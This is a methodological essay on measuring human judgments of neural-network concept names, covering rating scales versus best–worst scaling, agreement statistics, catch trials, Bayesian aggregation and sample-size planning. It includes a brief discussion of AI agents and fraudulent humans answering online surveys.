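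In a survey that covers many classes, each item should pair a class name with a concept name, because it makes little sense to ask whether "rocks" or "bread" is the better name without mentioning a class. Raters would then choose the most and the least closely connected pair from a set such as "cliff – rocks", "bakery – bread", "cliff – marsh" and "church – invoice".

### Split-half reliability

Researchers often calculate split-half reliability to judge whether a repeat of the survey would give the same ranking. They randomly split the answers to each item or set into two halves and score every item separately using each half. Then they measure the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They repeat this with many random splits and average the correlations.

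Kiritchenko and Mohammad used this measure to compare best–worst scaling with their nine-point scale. They tested 3,207 English terms, about half of them single words and half short phrases such as "nothing wrong". For the rating scale, 20 workers judged each term. For best–worst scaling, ten workers judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms. Each format therefore used about 64,000 answers, with about 32,000 in each half of the data.

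The split-half reliability was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. The two formats produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.93. Best–worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with about 10,000 answers in each half, roughly 30 per cent of the number the rating scale needed.

That saving is smaller than it sounds, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted each set as one answer even though the rater had to read four terms and make two choices. They didn't compare how much effort the two methods took. If a best–worst set takes more than about three times as long as a rating, the method saves no working time.

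The advantage also depended on the items. For single words, the reliabilities were 0.98 and 0.96, so a survey of names such as "rocks" may gain little. For positive phrases with a negating word, such as "nothing wrong", they were 0.79 and 0.17. Kiritchenko and Mohammad attribute the low figures to the complexity of the phrases. Another possible cause is that these 83 phrases have similar scores, which makes their ranking less stable. But that would affect both formats, so it can't fully explain the large gap. Longer concept names, such as "drops straight to the sea", might benefit more than single words do, although they may not behave like negated phrases.

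Kiritchenko and Mohammad summarised the ratings of each term by the average, the median and the most common answer, and the average gave the best results. An average can be the most useful summary for ranking thousands of terms even if it can mislead in a close comparison between two names.

### From sentiment to relatedness

In *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021) used best–worst scaling to measure how closely sentences are related, rather than how positive words sound. They collected 5,500 pairs of English sentences, arranged them in 11,000 sets of four pairs, and asked two workers to choose the most and least related pair in each set.

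Abdalla and colleagues' instructions gave examples and asked about "closeness in meaning", but contained no detailed rules. The split-half reliability was 0.84, although each half of the data had only about one answer per set. They conclude that fluent speakers share a consistent sense of relatedness. This is encouraging for surveys of concept names, where detailed rules for every kind of connection would be impractical.

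*SemRel2024* (Ousidhoum, Muhammad and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 13 languages, with two to four answers per set. Reliability ranged from 0.64 for Algerian Arabic to 0.96 for parts of the Marathi and Telugu data. The number of answers doesn't explain this range. With two answers per set, reliability was 0.85 for Afrikaans but only 0.68 for Indonesian. With four, it was 0.79 for one part of the Telugu data and 0.96 for another.

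The choice of sentence pairs may partly explain the reliability of these datasets. Ousidhoum and colleagues included pairs ranging from unrelated to nearly identical, because random pairs would mostly have been unrelated. A wide range of relatedness makes a ranking easier to reproduce. A model's top concepts for a class are likely to have a narrower range, since most should be at least somewhat related to the class name. A survey of such names could therefore have lower reliability than these datasets even if its raters were just as careful. Adding random words would raise the survey's reliability but would not help distinguish good names from slightly better ones.

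These datasets show that best–worst scaling can work for relatedness, but neither team collected a matching set of ratings with the same number of answers, so the datasets don't show that it works better than a rating scale. The direct comparison of the two formats is still the one made with sentiment terms.

### Choosing a format

Researchers who want to know whether names are good enough to show to users need an absolute measure, so a rating scale is the natural choice. They should write out what each answer means, include some random names as a lower reference point, and publish the number of raters who gave each answer. A target such as "at least 80 per cent of raters answer 4 or 5" is easier to interpret than an average of 4, and it doesn't assume that the steps between answers are equal. Researchers still have to justify the target, because the scale doesn't determine how good a name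 has to be.

Researchers can better rank a few naming methods by showing raters the names from every method for the same item and asking them to choose, which makes small but consistent differences easier to see. Raters can also rate each name, as they did for Bai and colleagues, to show whether the preferred name is good. Researchers should report conflicts between the choices and the ratings before removing any responses.

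Best–worst scaling is the strongest candidate for ranking hundreds of names, especially when the budget allows only a few answers per name. A researcher might use it to find the worst tenth of a model's concept names and rewrite them. To find where acceptable names begin, the researcher could ask a separate group to rate 20 names, spread evenly through the ranking, from 1 to 5. If the ratings fall below 3 about two thirds of the way down, the names below that point need attention, even though many are far from the bottom.

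## Disagreement, careless answers and repeatability

Suppose three raters judge how closely "gibraltar" is connected with "cliff", and answer 5, 2 and 1. The 5 may come from someone who has seen photographs of the Rock, the 2 from someone who clicked without reading, and the 1 from someone who thought the question was about similarity and that a British territory isn't a kind of cliff. Each cause needs a different response, but a reader can't identify them from the average of 2.7.

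### Why raters disagree

Careless raters tend to contradict themselves. Researchers can test for this by repeating a few items later in the survey, switching the two sides if raters are choosing between lists. Some inconsistency is normal, since Kiritchenko and Mohammad's workers changed 37 per cent of their ratings on a nine-point scale. A rater who changes far more answers than others do, or who moves from 5 to 1, is more suspicious. Researchers can exclude such raters, but should set the rule for doing so before seeing the results, so that they can't choose the rule that gives the better score.

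Raters who interpret the question differently give consistent answers but disagree with others in a predictable way. Someone judging similarity instead of relatedness will probably rate "canyon" above "rocks" for "cliff", and "shop" above "bread" for "bakery". Excluding these raters would be a mistake, because they answered carefully. To test whether the wording causes the disagreement, researchers can give a random half of the raters an extra instruction, such as to count any kind of connection. If raters in that half agree more closely, the question needs rewriting.

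Sometimes the concept name is too vague to rate. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to tick the images that showed a named concept. One of the automatic methods they tested sometimes produced the name "Undetermined Selectivity", and no instruction could help a rater decide which images show that.

Some disagreement remains after researchers have clarified the question, because raters differ in what they know and what they associate with a name. A rock climber and someone who has never left a flat city may disagree about "ledge". Researchers can check for this by asking raters, after the last item, which of the less common names they knew, and then comparing the ratings of those who knew a name with the ratings of those who didn't. The disagreement may not need correcting, because if half of the raters don't know "montserrat", that is a finding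 about how useful the name is. However, Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may favour simple names over complex ones that require expert knowledge, so a survey about names for knee x-rays should recruit people who read knee x-rays.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement:

percent agreement = pairs of matching answers to the same item ÷ all pairs of answers to the same item

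Its weakness is that raters can agree often just because nearly everyone gives the same answer to everything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For answers such as "related" and "unrelated", the observed disagreement is the share of pairs of answers to the same item that differ. The expected disagreement is the share that would differ if answers were paired at random across all items. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. For ordered ratings, researchers can count larger differences as worse, so that a 4 and a 5 reduce alpha less than a 1 and a 5. Alpha also works when each rater judges only some of the items, as in most online surveys.

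Here are two invented surveys in which two raters judge 20 concept names each.

| Names in the survey | Both "related" | Both "unrelated" | One of each | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 top concepts | 18 | 0 | 2 | 90% | −0.03 |
| 10 top concepts, 10 random words | 9 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 0.81 |

In the first survey, 38 of the 40 answers are "related" and two are "unrelated". Two answers drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 38 × 2 ÷ (40 × 39), or about 0.097. The raters differed on two of the 20 names, a rate of 0.1, so alpha is slightly below zero. In the second survey, random pairs would differ about half the time, so the same 90 per cent agreement is much further above chance.

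The low alpha means that the first pair of raters' answers give no evidence that they can tell better names from worse ones. It doesn't show that they were careless, because all 20 names may be good, as can easily happen with a model's top concepts. Adding random words to the survey raises alpha, just as it raises split-half reliability. Neither percent agreement nor alpha means much without the number of raters who gave each answer.

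For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items:

intraclass correlation = item variance ÷ (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

Rater variance comes from differences in strictness, and remaining variance from everything else, including careless clicks. Some versions of the intraclass correlation leave out rater variance. Suppose one rater gives three names 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter rater gives them 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1 if strictness doesn't count as disagreement and 0.67 if it does. The version that ignores strictness is suitable for ranking names when every rater judges all of them. The version that counts it is safer for checking whether names reach a fixed standard, such as an average of 4. The correlation is also higher for the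 average of several ratings than for a single rating, so researchers should say which they used.

Oikarinen and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance similarly to alpha. In a test with ten neurons, crowd workers reached a kappa of 0.395, while three of the researchers rating images for the same neurons reached 0.774. Much of the crowd's disagreement therefore didn't come from the images. The researchers knew exactly what the question meant, so the gap reflects their better understanding of the task as well as their greater care. In the main study, where software had chosen the names, the crowd's kappa was only 0.274 for one classifier and 0.191 for the other. Oikarinen and colleagues blame this low agreement on poor answers, ambiguity in the task and poor names.

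### Catch trials

Barua and colleagues used catch trials, which are items with an obvious answer, to find inattentive raters. Each participant answered 45 real questions and five catch trials in random order. In a catch trial, one list came from people who had looked at the photographs and the other from a random word generator. The researchers excluded anyone who chose the random words more than once.

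They recruited 300 participants and report that 253 failed no catch trials, 22 failed exactly one and 35 failed more than one, which adds up to 310. The 35 exclusions are probably correct, because they leave 265 participants, and the published vote totals fit 265 raters exactly. If so, the other two groups should add up to 265, not 275. A single wrong digit would explain the discrepancy, if either 243 participants failed none or 12 failed one. The error doesn't affect the votes, but it leaves the number of people who failed exactly one trial uncertain.

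The rule excludes most, but not all, people who click at random. With two options per trial, someone who guesses every time has a 19 per cent chance of failing at most one of the five trials. Someone who reads half of the questions and guesses the rest has a 63 per cent chance. If all 35 excluded participants were guessing throughout, about eight other guessers probably passed.

Passing the catch trials is also weak evidence that a rater read carefully. To reject a list of random words, a rater only has to notice one word that has nothing to do with the photographs. Comparing two sensible lists takes more effort. In the beauty salon example, a rater had to read to the end of GPT-4's list to find "public transport". Someone who read only the first concept in each list could pass every catch trial and still add mostly noise to the real comparisons.

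A harder check could show two lists that differ by one word, such as "bread, cake, counter, pastry" and "bread, cake, snorkel, pastry". The rater would have to read both to find the mistake. Researchers should try such items on a few careful people first, because a wrong answer to a difficult item may be an honest disagreement. If they used "gibraltar" as a check and excluded everyone who called it unrelated to "cliff", they would increase agreement by removing the people who disagreed with them.

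A worker's record on the platform doesn't guarantee careful answers. Oikarinen and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 per cent. About 23 per cent of the ratings in their test still contradicted the ImageNet labels. Some of those labels are wrong or ambiguous, so the figure probably overstates the workers' errors.

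### Repeating the survey with new raters

Agreement coefficients and split-half reliability estimate how repeatable a survey is from a single set of answers. Running the survey again is a more direct test, and Barua and colleagues did this for one comparison. They gave new raters from the same platform, for the same pay, the human and ECII lists that Widmer and colleagues had tested. Raters chose the human lists over the ECII lists 87 per cent of the time in the first study and 83 per cent in the second.

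The results for individual scene pairs were also similar. For the first eleven pairs in the published tables, the human lists' vote shares in the two studies have a correlation of 0.88. The share fell for nine of these pairs, for example from 94 to 86 per cent for bedroom and park. It rose for the other two, from 79 to 83 per cent for office and playground and from 66 to 72 per cent for beauty salon and forest path.

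Barua and colleagues suggest that differences between participants may explain some of the variation. The catch trials support this, because the same rule excluded 35 participants in the second study but only four of Widmer and colleagues' 300. About eight raters who guessed probably still passed the catch trials, but it would take about 31 raters answering every question at random to explain the whole drop from 87 per cent to 83. Raters who paid attention only some of the time could explain more of the drop. So could the change in the third list, because people who have just seen GPT-4's lists may judge ECII's differently from people who have just seen semi-random ones.

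The repeat study is good evidence that a new group of crowd workers would prefer these human lists to these ECII lists. It is less informative about other scenes or lists because it reused the original ones. It also wasn't fully independent, since two of its three researchers had worked on the first study.

### Combining noisy answers

When several people judge the same item, researchers have to combine their answers into one result. An average shows what share of raters said "yes", so 60 "yes" answers out of 100 give 0.6 and 95 give 0.95. A majority vote turns both into "yes". A majority vote makes sense if each item has a correct answer and researchers only need that answer, but it doesn't show how divided the raters were.

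Both methods do badly when raters make many mistakes and what they are looking for is rare. Suppose ten out of 1,000 images show a canyon, and a rater misjudges 23 per cent of the images with a canyon and 23 per cent of those without. The rater will tick about eight of the ten canyon images and 228 of the others. With three such raters and a majority vote, about 133 images without a canyon would still be ticked.

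Bayesian aggregation takes account of both the error rate and the rarity. It starts with a probability p that the concept is present, before anyone has voted, and updates it with the votes:

P(present, given the votes) = p × L₁ ÷ (p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₀)

L₁ is the probability of getting these votes if the concept is present, and L₀ is the probability if it is absent. With an error rate of 23 per cent and two "yes" votes out of three, L₁ is proportional to 0.77² × 0.23 and L₀ to 0.23² × 0.77. Oikarinen and colleagues set p to 0.05 for every image in one version, and in another used an estimate from SigLIP, which, like CLIP, scores how well an image matches a text. The last column below is for an image with a SigLIP estimate of 0.6.

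| "Yes" votes | Average | Majority vote | Bayesian, p = 0.05 | Bayesian, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | present | 66% | 98% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | present | 15% | 83% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | absent | 2% | 31% |

When p is 0.05, two "yes" votes for a canyon are more likely to be wrong than right, but the same two votes are convincing if SigLIP had already assigned a canyon a high probability.

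Oikarinen and colleagues collected nine ratings per image on 600 images for each of ten neurons, and compared the results with ImageNet's labels. They estimate that Bayesian aggregation reduces the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. Choosing more informative images to show raters reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of their main study from about $90,000 to $2,160.

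These savings depend heavily on the test. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reported factors of about five and 30. Its test covered only five neurons, with 300 images each, and found an error rate of 13 per cent. In that version, Bayesian aggregation with a fixed p did only about as well as a majority vote, so the saving came mostly from SigLIP.

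Using SigLIP also means that the final score is no longer purely a human judgment. In the main study, the score for a naming method was the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the named concept. Linear Explanations, the highest-scoring method, had used SigLIP to choose its names. For one of the two classifiers, it scored 0.10 with a fixed p, and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.09. With SigLIP's estimates, the scores were 0.25 and 0.16, and the lead was statistically significant only with these estimates. Linear Explanations came first either way, but the methods in third and last place swapped places. Researchers who use a model in this way should therefore also publish the results without it.

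Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a version that allowed some images and names to be harder to judge than others. It did slightly worse than the one that assumed a single error rate, possibly because even nine ratings were too few to estimate each image's difficulty.

Bayesian aggregation suits questions that usually have a correct answer, such as "Can you see a canyon?". It is much less suitable for asking how closely "gibraltar" is connected with "cliff". If people who know the Rock of Gibraltar say "closely" and others say "not at all", neither group is wrong, and a formula that treats the smaller group as mistaken would remove a real difference between them.

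### Answers from language models

A newer worry is that some answers come from AI. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* distinguishes AI agents, which can pose as participants and complete a survey alone, from real participants who use a chatbot for help. Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific both forbid AI tools in surveys, but enforcing the ban depends on detecting violations.

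Attention checks may not detect AI-generated answers. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent he had built to answer surveys. According to his abstract, reproduced in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025), the agent passed instruction-following tasks, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose non-human respondents, with a success rate of 99.8 per cent. Such an agent would easily reject a list of random words.

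An agent can pass these checks, but that doesn't show that many surveys contain answers from agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that looked for such answers with a detection tool from Prolific. The tool flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were mostly low quality, whereas three chatbots the researchers tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers concluded that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts that fill in forms automatically, not from chatbots.

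Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool because the company hasn't released it. In a trial, the tool identified all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of 124 from people. But the trial used only five AI systems, so it doesn't show how well the tool would detect an agent designed to avoid it. The trial was also too small to measure rare errors, since a tool that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of people would have an 8 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 124 of them. Some or all of the "fewer than 1 per cent" could therefore be false alarms, and the tool could also have missed some well-disguised agents.

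Other evidence is also disputed. One group of researchers suggested that response-time patterns showed bots had already entered one of their Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's demonstration that those patterns were not enough to establish this, though they still consider such studies vulnerable. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the problem by confusing separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific.

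Human fraud may be the larger problem for now. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found people trading Mechanical Turk worker identities and sharing tips for getting into surveys. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment. Such raters are especially damaging to a survey of concept names, because they might know "bread" and "bakery" but have to guess at "ledge" or "crag".

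Raters who click at random lower agreement, but raters who copy their answers from the same chatbot would agree unusually often, which would raise alpha and make the survey look more reliable. If a similar model had also chosen the concept names, the high ratings might show only that the models give similar answers. Removing raters who disagree with the majority would make this worse, because it could exclude those who answered for themselves.

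WU Vienna recommends tasks that make using AI difficult or unattractive. Rating two familiar words takes a few seconds, so a person gains little by asking a chatbot. Writing a name for a set of images takes longer and probably tempts more people to get help. Neither task stops an AI agent from completing the whole survey by itself. To check for this, researchers could have a small group rate some of the same names in a supervised room. If the online raters agree with one another much more closely than the supervised group does, or consistently rate names from a language model higher, the online answers need investigation.

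## How many raters and how many items

A survey can be too small even if every rater is human and careful. If 100 people each judge the same 20 concept names, the survey has 100 raters, 20 items and 2,000 judgments. Reporting only the 2,000 judgments makes the survey sound large, but a claim about how well the method names concepts rests on 20 names. Adding raters would give a more precise measure of what people think of those 20 names, but no information about the thousands of others the method produced.

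### Items are a sample too

Psychologists who study language met this problem decades ago. An experimenter might show 50 people 20 nouns and 20 verbs, find that they recognised the nouns faster, and conclude that people generally recognise nouns faster than verbs. The usual statistical test allowed for the chance that the results would differ with another 50 people, but not with another 40 words. Clark criticised this practice in 1973, and it became known as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the test treats the words as fixed when they are a sample. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, say the critique profoundly affected later research, but argue that people often misunderstood it.

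The same problem arises with stimuli other than words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of a study in which people respond to faces from two ethnic groups. The researchers want conclusions that hold for other people and other faces. Researchers who run a survey of concept names likewise want conclusions that hold for other raters and other names, not just for the, say, 20 names in the survey.

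Treating only the raters or only the items as a sample can produce many false findings. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with linguistic materials and counted how often different tests reported an effect that wasn't there. In extreme cases, tests that allowed only for variation among people, or only for variation among items, could do so at least ten times as often as intended, so a test with an intended error rate of 5 per cent would report a false effect at least half the time.

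The usual remedy is a multilevel model, which estimates the variation among raters and among items together. In *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, Baayen recommends these models over separate tests for people and items, and points to logistic versions for answers with two options, such as a choice between two lists. For ratings from 1 to 5, researchers can add a term for each item to the cumulative link mixed model.

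When researchers plan a study, they can estimate its power, which is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) explain in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* that conventional power calculations are wrong when both people and stimuli are samples, because they leave out variation among the stimuli.

### How precise is a difference between two methods?

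Suppose two methods have each named the same concepts. For each item, a rater scores both names from 1 to 5, and the researcher subtracts one score from the other. Here a judgment is one rater's difference for one item. If the judgments are spread evenly, the variance of the average difference is:

variance = σ²item ÷ I + σ²rater ÷ R + σ²error ÷ N

I is the number of items, R the number of raters and N the number of judgments. The three standard deviations describe different kinds of variation:

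- σitem is how much the true difference between the methods varies from item to item. One method may name animals well and landscapes badly.
- σrater is how much raters vary in their general preference for one method, for example because some like longer names. Strictness doesn't count, because it affects both scores and cancels out.
- σerror is everything else that changes a single judgment, such as a careless click or an unusual association.

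The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the true average difference usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one. The next table uses invented but plausible standard deviations of 0.8 for items, 0.3 for raters and 1.2 for error.

| Items | Raters | Judgments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.07 |
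| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.22 |

In the first row, the item term is 0.64 ÷ 20 = 0.032, while the other two terms add only 0.0016, so using ten times as many raters makes no visible difference to the standard error. Spreading the original 2,000 judgments over 200 items cuts it by more than half. A lead of a quarter of a point would be indistinguishable from zero in the first survey but clear in the third.

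The last row shows the opposite mistake. With only two raters, their personal preferences dominate the result however many items they judge.

The item term drops out if the survey covers every item the claim is about. For example, if a model has only 20 concepts and raters judge all of them, researchers can leave the term out when they report results for that model. They need to include it if they also recommend the naming method for other models.

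### GPT-4 and ECII, counted by scene pair

Barua and colleagues had few items and many raters. They collected 3,975 votes on GPT-4's concept lists against ECII's, but all of the votes concerned the same 45 pairs of scene categories. GPT-4's lists won 2,514 of them, or 63.2 per cent. Treating each vote as an independent observation gives this margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level:

1.96 × √(0.632 × 0.368 ÷ 3,975) = 0.015

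The result is 63.2 per cent, plus or minus 1.5 points. That margin covers only how the vote might have varied with other raters and the same 45 scene pairs. Anyone deciding whether to use GPT-4 for other scenes needs to treat the scene pairs as the sample.

GPT-4's share of the vote, calculated separately for each of the 45 pairs, again averages 63.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 23.5 points. Dividing the standard deviation by √45 gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Multiplying that by 2.02, the appropriate value for 45 observations, gives a margin of 7.1 points, so the interval runs from about 56 to 70 per cent. For the study's other two comparisons, the same calculation also gives much wider margins than pooling the votes does.

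| Comparison | Share of votes | Margin, votes as the sample | Margin, scene pairs as the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| People over ECII | 83% | ±1.2 points | ±4 points |
| People over GPT-4 | 69% | ±1.4 points | ±6 points |
| GPT-4 over ECII | 63% | ±1.5 points | ±7 points |

All three conclusions still hold, because none of the wider intervals reaches 50 per cent. A simple count of scene pairs is consistent with this. GPT-4's lists won 31, lost 12 and tied two, and if the two sources were equally likely to win a pair, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The size of the advantage is less certain, however, because the wider margin allows a true share of 58 per cent, which the pooled margin would rule out.

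Almost all of the spread between scene pairs reflects real differences, because with about 88 votes per pair, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 4.5 points. Unlimited votes on the same 45 pairs would have narrowed the margin of error only from 7.1 to 6.9 points. Ten votes per pair would have given a margin of about 8 points, and Barua and colleagues could have collected that many from 30 participants instead of 265, provided that raters' general preferences don't differ much. If they had instead spread their 3,975 votes over 450 scene pairs, the margin would have been about 2.5 points. Writing human lists for 450 pairs would take a lot of work, but the comparison between GPT-4 and ECII doesn't need them.

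The wider margin applies to other scenes only if these 45 pairs are typical. Each list also depended on one set of eight photographs per category, and GPT-4 ran at a setting that lets its answers vary between runs. Both the choice of photographs and the variation in GPT-4's answers add to the spread between pairs, so the wider margin partly accounts for them. Barua and colleagues thank a reviewer for suggesting a larger sample of images.

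Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015) argue in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants, and that it often needs more stimuli than the original study had.

### What 89 judgments can detect

Barua and colleagues planned their sample size following the earlier study by Widmer and colleagues. They aimed for at least 89 judgments per comparison in each scene pair, which they describe as enough to detect a medium effect (f² = 0.15) with 95 per cent power.

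f² comes from linear regression. It is the variance a predictor explains divided by the variance it leaves unexplained, so 0.15 means the predictor explains about 13 per cent of the total variance. The figure of 89 matches the standard calculation for a regression with one predictor. A quick approximation, (1.96 + 1.645)² ÷ 0.15, gives about 87, and the exact method gives slightly more. But a rater who chooses between two lists doesn't produce a measurement on a continuous scale, and it isn't clear what an f² of 0.15 would mean as a share of votes.

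It is easier to ask directly what 89 choices can detect. If raters have no preference, each list should get about 44 or 45 votes, and a list needs at least 55 for the result to be significant at the 5 per cent level. To reach 55 votes in 95 per cent of surveys, it must have the support of about 69 per cent of all potential raters. Smaller preferences need far more votes:

| True preference | Votes needed for 95% power |
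|---|---|
| 69% against 31% | about 89 |
| 60% against 40% | about 320 |
| 55% against 45% | about 1,300 |

Eighty-nine votes are enough to detect a strong preference within one scene pair, but often too few to detect a moderate one. In about eight of the 45 pairs, the vote between GPT-4 and ECII was too close to show which list raters preferred. This matters for identifying the scenes GPT-4 handles badly.

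The target is irrelevant to the overall comparison because it doesn't specify the number of scene pairs. A study with 89 votes on each of five scene pairs would also have met the target.

### How many raters per item

The number of raters per item matters most when researchers want a dependable score for each name, for example to find the worst names and rewrite them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows as more raters judge each item:

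reliability of the average of k raters = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of a single rater's scores, which a researcher can estimate with the intraclass correlation for single ratings. If ρ is 0.3, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.9 ÷ 1.6 = 0.56.

| Raters per item | Reliability if ρ = 0.3 | Reliability if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
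| 5 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

These studies often use three raters per item. The table shows that whether three are enough depends on ρ, the correlation between two raters. In WordSim-353, pairs of raters correlated at 0.611 on average, which is close to the right-hand column. A model's top concepts are more alike than those word pairs, so ρ will probably be lower. With a reliability of 0.56, a second survey could pick out a rather different set of worst names.

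The formula assumes that the extra raters are as good as the first ones and that their errors are independent. If raters copied their answers from the same chatbot, their errors would not be independent, and adding more of these raters would help much less than the formula predicts.

When the goal is to compare two methods, one rater per item can be the most efficient choice. Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021) tested this with systems that generate sentences in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one sentence from each of two systems and chose the more natural one. The researchers collected ten answers for each of 500 sentence pairs. They then drew smaller samples from these answers and used a statistical bound to find how many answers they needed to identify the preferred system with 99 per cent confidence.

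| Comparison | One worker per pair | Majority of seven workers |
|---|---|---|
| Very different systems | 11 answers | 70 answers |
| Similar systems, first survey | 273 answers | 501 answers |
| Similar systems, second survey | 187 answers | 509 answers |

The 70 answers in the first row are seven votes on each of ten sentence pairs, the fewest pairs at which the rule could stop. The majority must therefore have favoured the better system on all ten pairs every time, so most of the extra votes were unnecessary. Extra votes on a pair correct an occasional wrong answer, but another pair gives new information about the systems.

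The saving depends on having enough items. When Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues raised the required confidence to 99.99 per cent for the similar systems, about half of the single-worker samples in the first survey ran out of sentence pairs before there was a decision. Their rule also checks for a winner after every answer, so there are many points at which a chance run of answers could end the study early, and the true error rate could be higher than the stated one.

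With one rater per item, researchers can't measure agreement or tell whether a low score reflects a bad name or a careless rater. Two or three raters per item are a reasonable compromise if the survey has to do both.

### The studies side by side

Studies that test concept names vary widely in how many items they include and how many raters they use. The counts in the table include only the judgments behind a main result, not control questions.

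| Study | Items | Raters | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,100 concepts (100 in each of 11 datasets) | 477 in total, 3 per concept | 3,300 |
| Rao and colleagues | 24 features | 22 | up to 528 |
| Oikarinen and Weng, small study | 500 neurons | 2 | 1,000 |
| Bai and colleagues | 1,000 neurons (800 and 200 in two classifiers) | 3 per neuron | 3,000, of which they kept 2,187 |
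| Wittenmayer and colleagues, consistency task | 908 concepts | 152 in total, 5 planned per concept | up to 4,540 |
| Guide Labs, phase 2 | 34 concepts | 8 in total, about 6 per concept | 205 per type of label |
| Widmer and colleagues | 45 scene pairs | 296 in total, about 99 per pair | 4,436 per comparison |
| Barua and colleagues | 45 scene pairs | 265 in total, about 88 per pair | 3,975 per comparison |
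| *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* | 100 neurons per classifier | 2 per image, 90 images per neuron | 18,000 per method and classifier |

Bai and colleagues collected fewer judgments than Barua and colleagues did for a single comparison, but they covered many more items. Their design is better for generalising to other neurons in the layers they tested, while Barua and colleagues' design is better for describing what people think of particular lists, and this difference can't be seen from the number of judgments.

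Rao and colleagues' study used few raters and few items. Only 15 of the 24 features came from their own method, five from each of three groups, so one unusual feature could noticeably change a group's average. Recruiting more raters internally wouldn't have made the rater pool more representative of the public.

In the Guide Labs study, the software's labels scored 0.48 points higher than human-written names. With the standard deviations assumed earlier, 34 concepts and eight annotators would give that difference a standard error of about 0.19. The difference would probably still be real, but it could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9 points. The actual standard deviations may differ, and eight people are too few to estimate how much annotators vary.

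*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* has the most judgments by far, because raters had to search many images for each named concept. The researchers still calculated standard errors across the 100 neurons instead of the thousands of answers, which is the right choice for a claim about naming methods. For one classifier, when raters' answers were combined without using SigLIP's estimates, the best method scored 0.178 and the next best 0.158, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013. Those figures alone aren't enough to determine whether the lead is real. Since every method named the same neurons, the standard error of the per-neuron differences between the two methods would be more informative.

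### Planning a study from a pilot

A researcher should start with the claim and the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose the claim is that one method names a model's concepts better than another, and that a lead of less than 0.25 points on a five-point scale wouldn't justify switching. The main survey must then be able to detect a difference of 0.25 points.

Next comes a pilot, to estimate the three standard deviations. The researcher could draw 30 concepts at random from the model and have ten people rate both names for all 30. Because everyone judges everything, the calculation is short. Suppose a multilevel model puts the error variance at 1.44, and the average differences for the 30 items have a variance of 0.784. Each item's average still contains a tenth of the error variance, so:

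σ²item = 0.784 − 1.44 ÷ 10 = 0.64

Each rater's average contains a thirtieth of the error variance. If those averages have a variance of 0.138, then:

σ²rater = 0.138 − 1.44 ÷ 30 = 0.09

These are the standard deviations of 0.8, 0.3 and 1.2 used earlier. For 80 per cent power, a common target, the standard error must be no more than the smallest important difference divided by 2.8, which is 0.25 ÷ 2.8 = 0.089. With 100 raters in total, the formula gives these options:

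| Raters per item | Items needed | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 295 | 295 |
| 3 | 159 | 477 |
| 10 | 111 | 1,110 |

With fewer than 91 items, no number of raters per item would be enough, because the variation among items alone would be too large. Within these limits, the choice depends on cost. If each item needs a checked definition or a set of images, 159 items with three raters each may be cheaper than 295 with one. If the researcher also wants a reliable score for each name, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a separate minimum number of raters per item, and the survey should meet both requirements.

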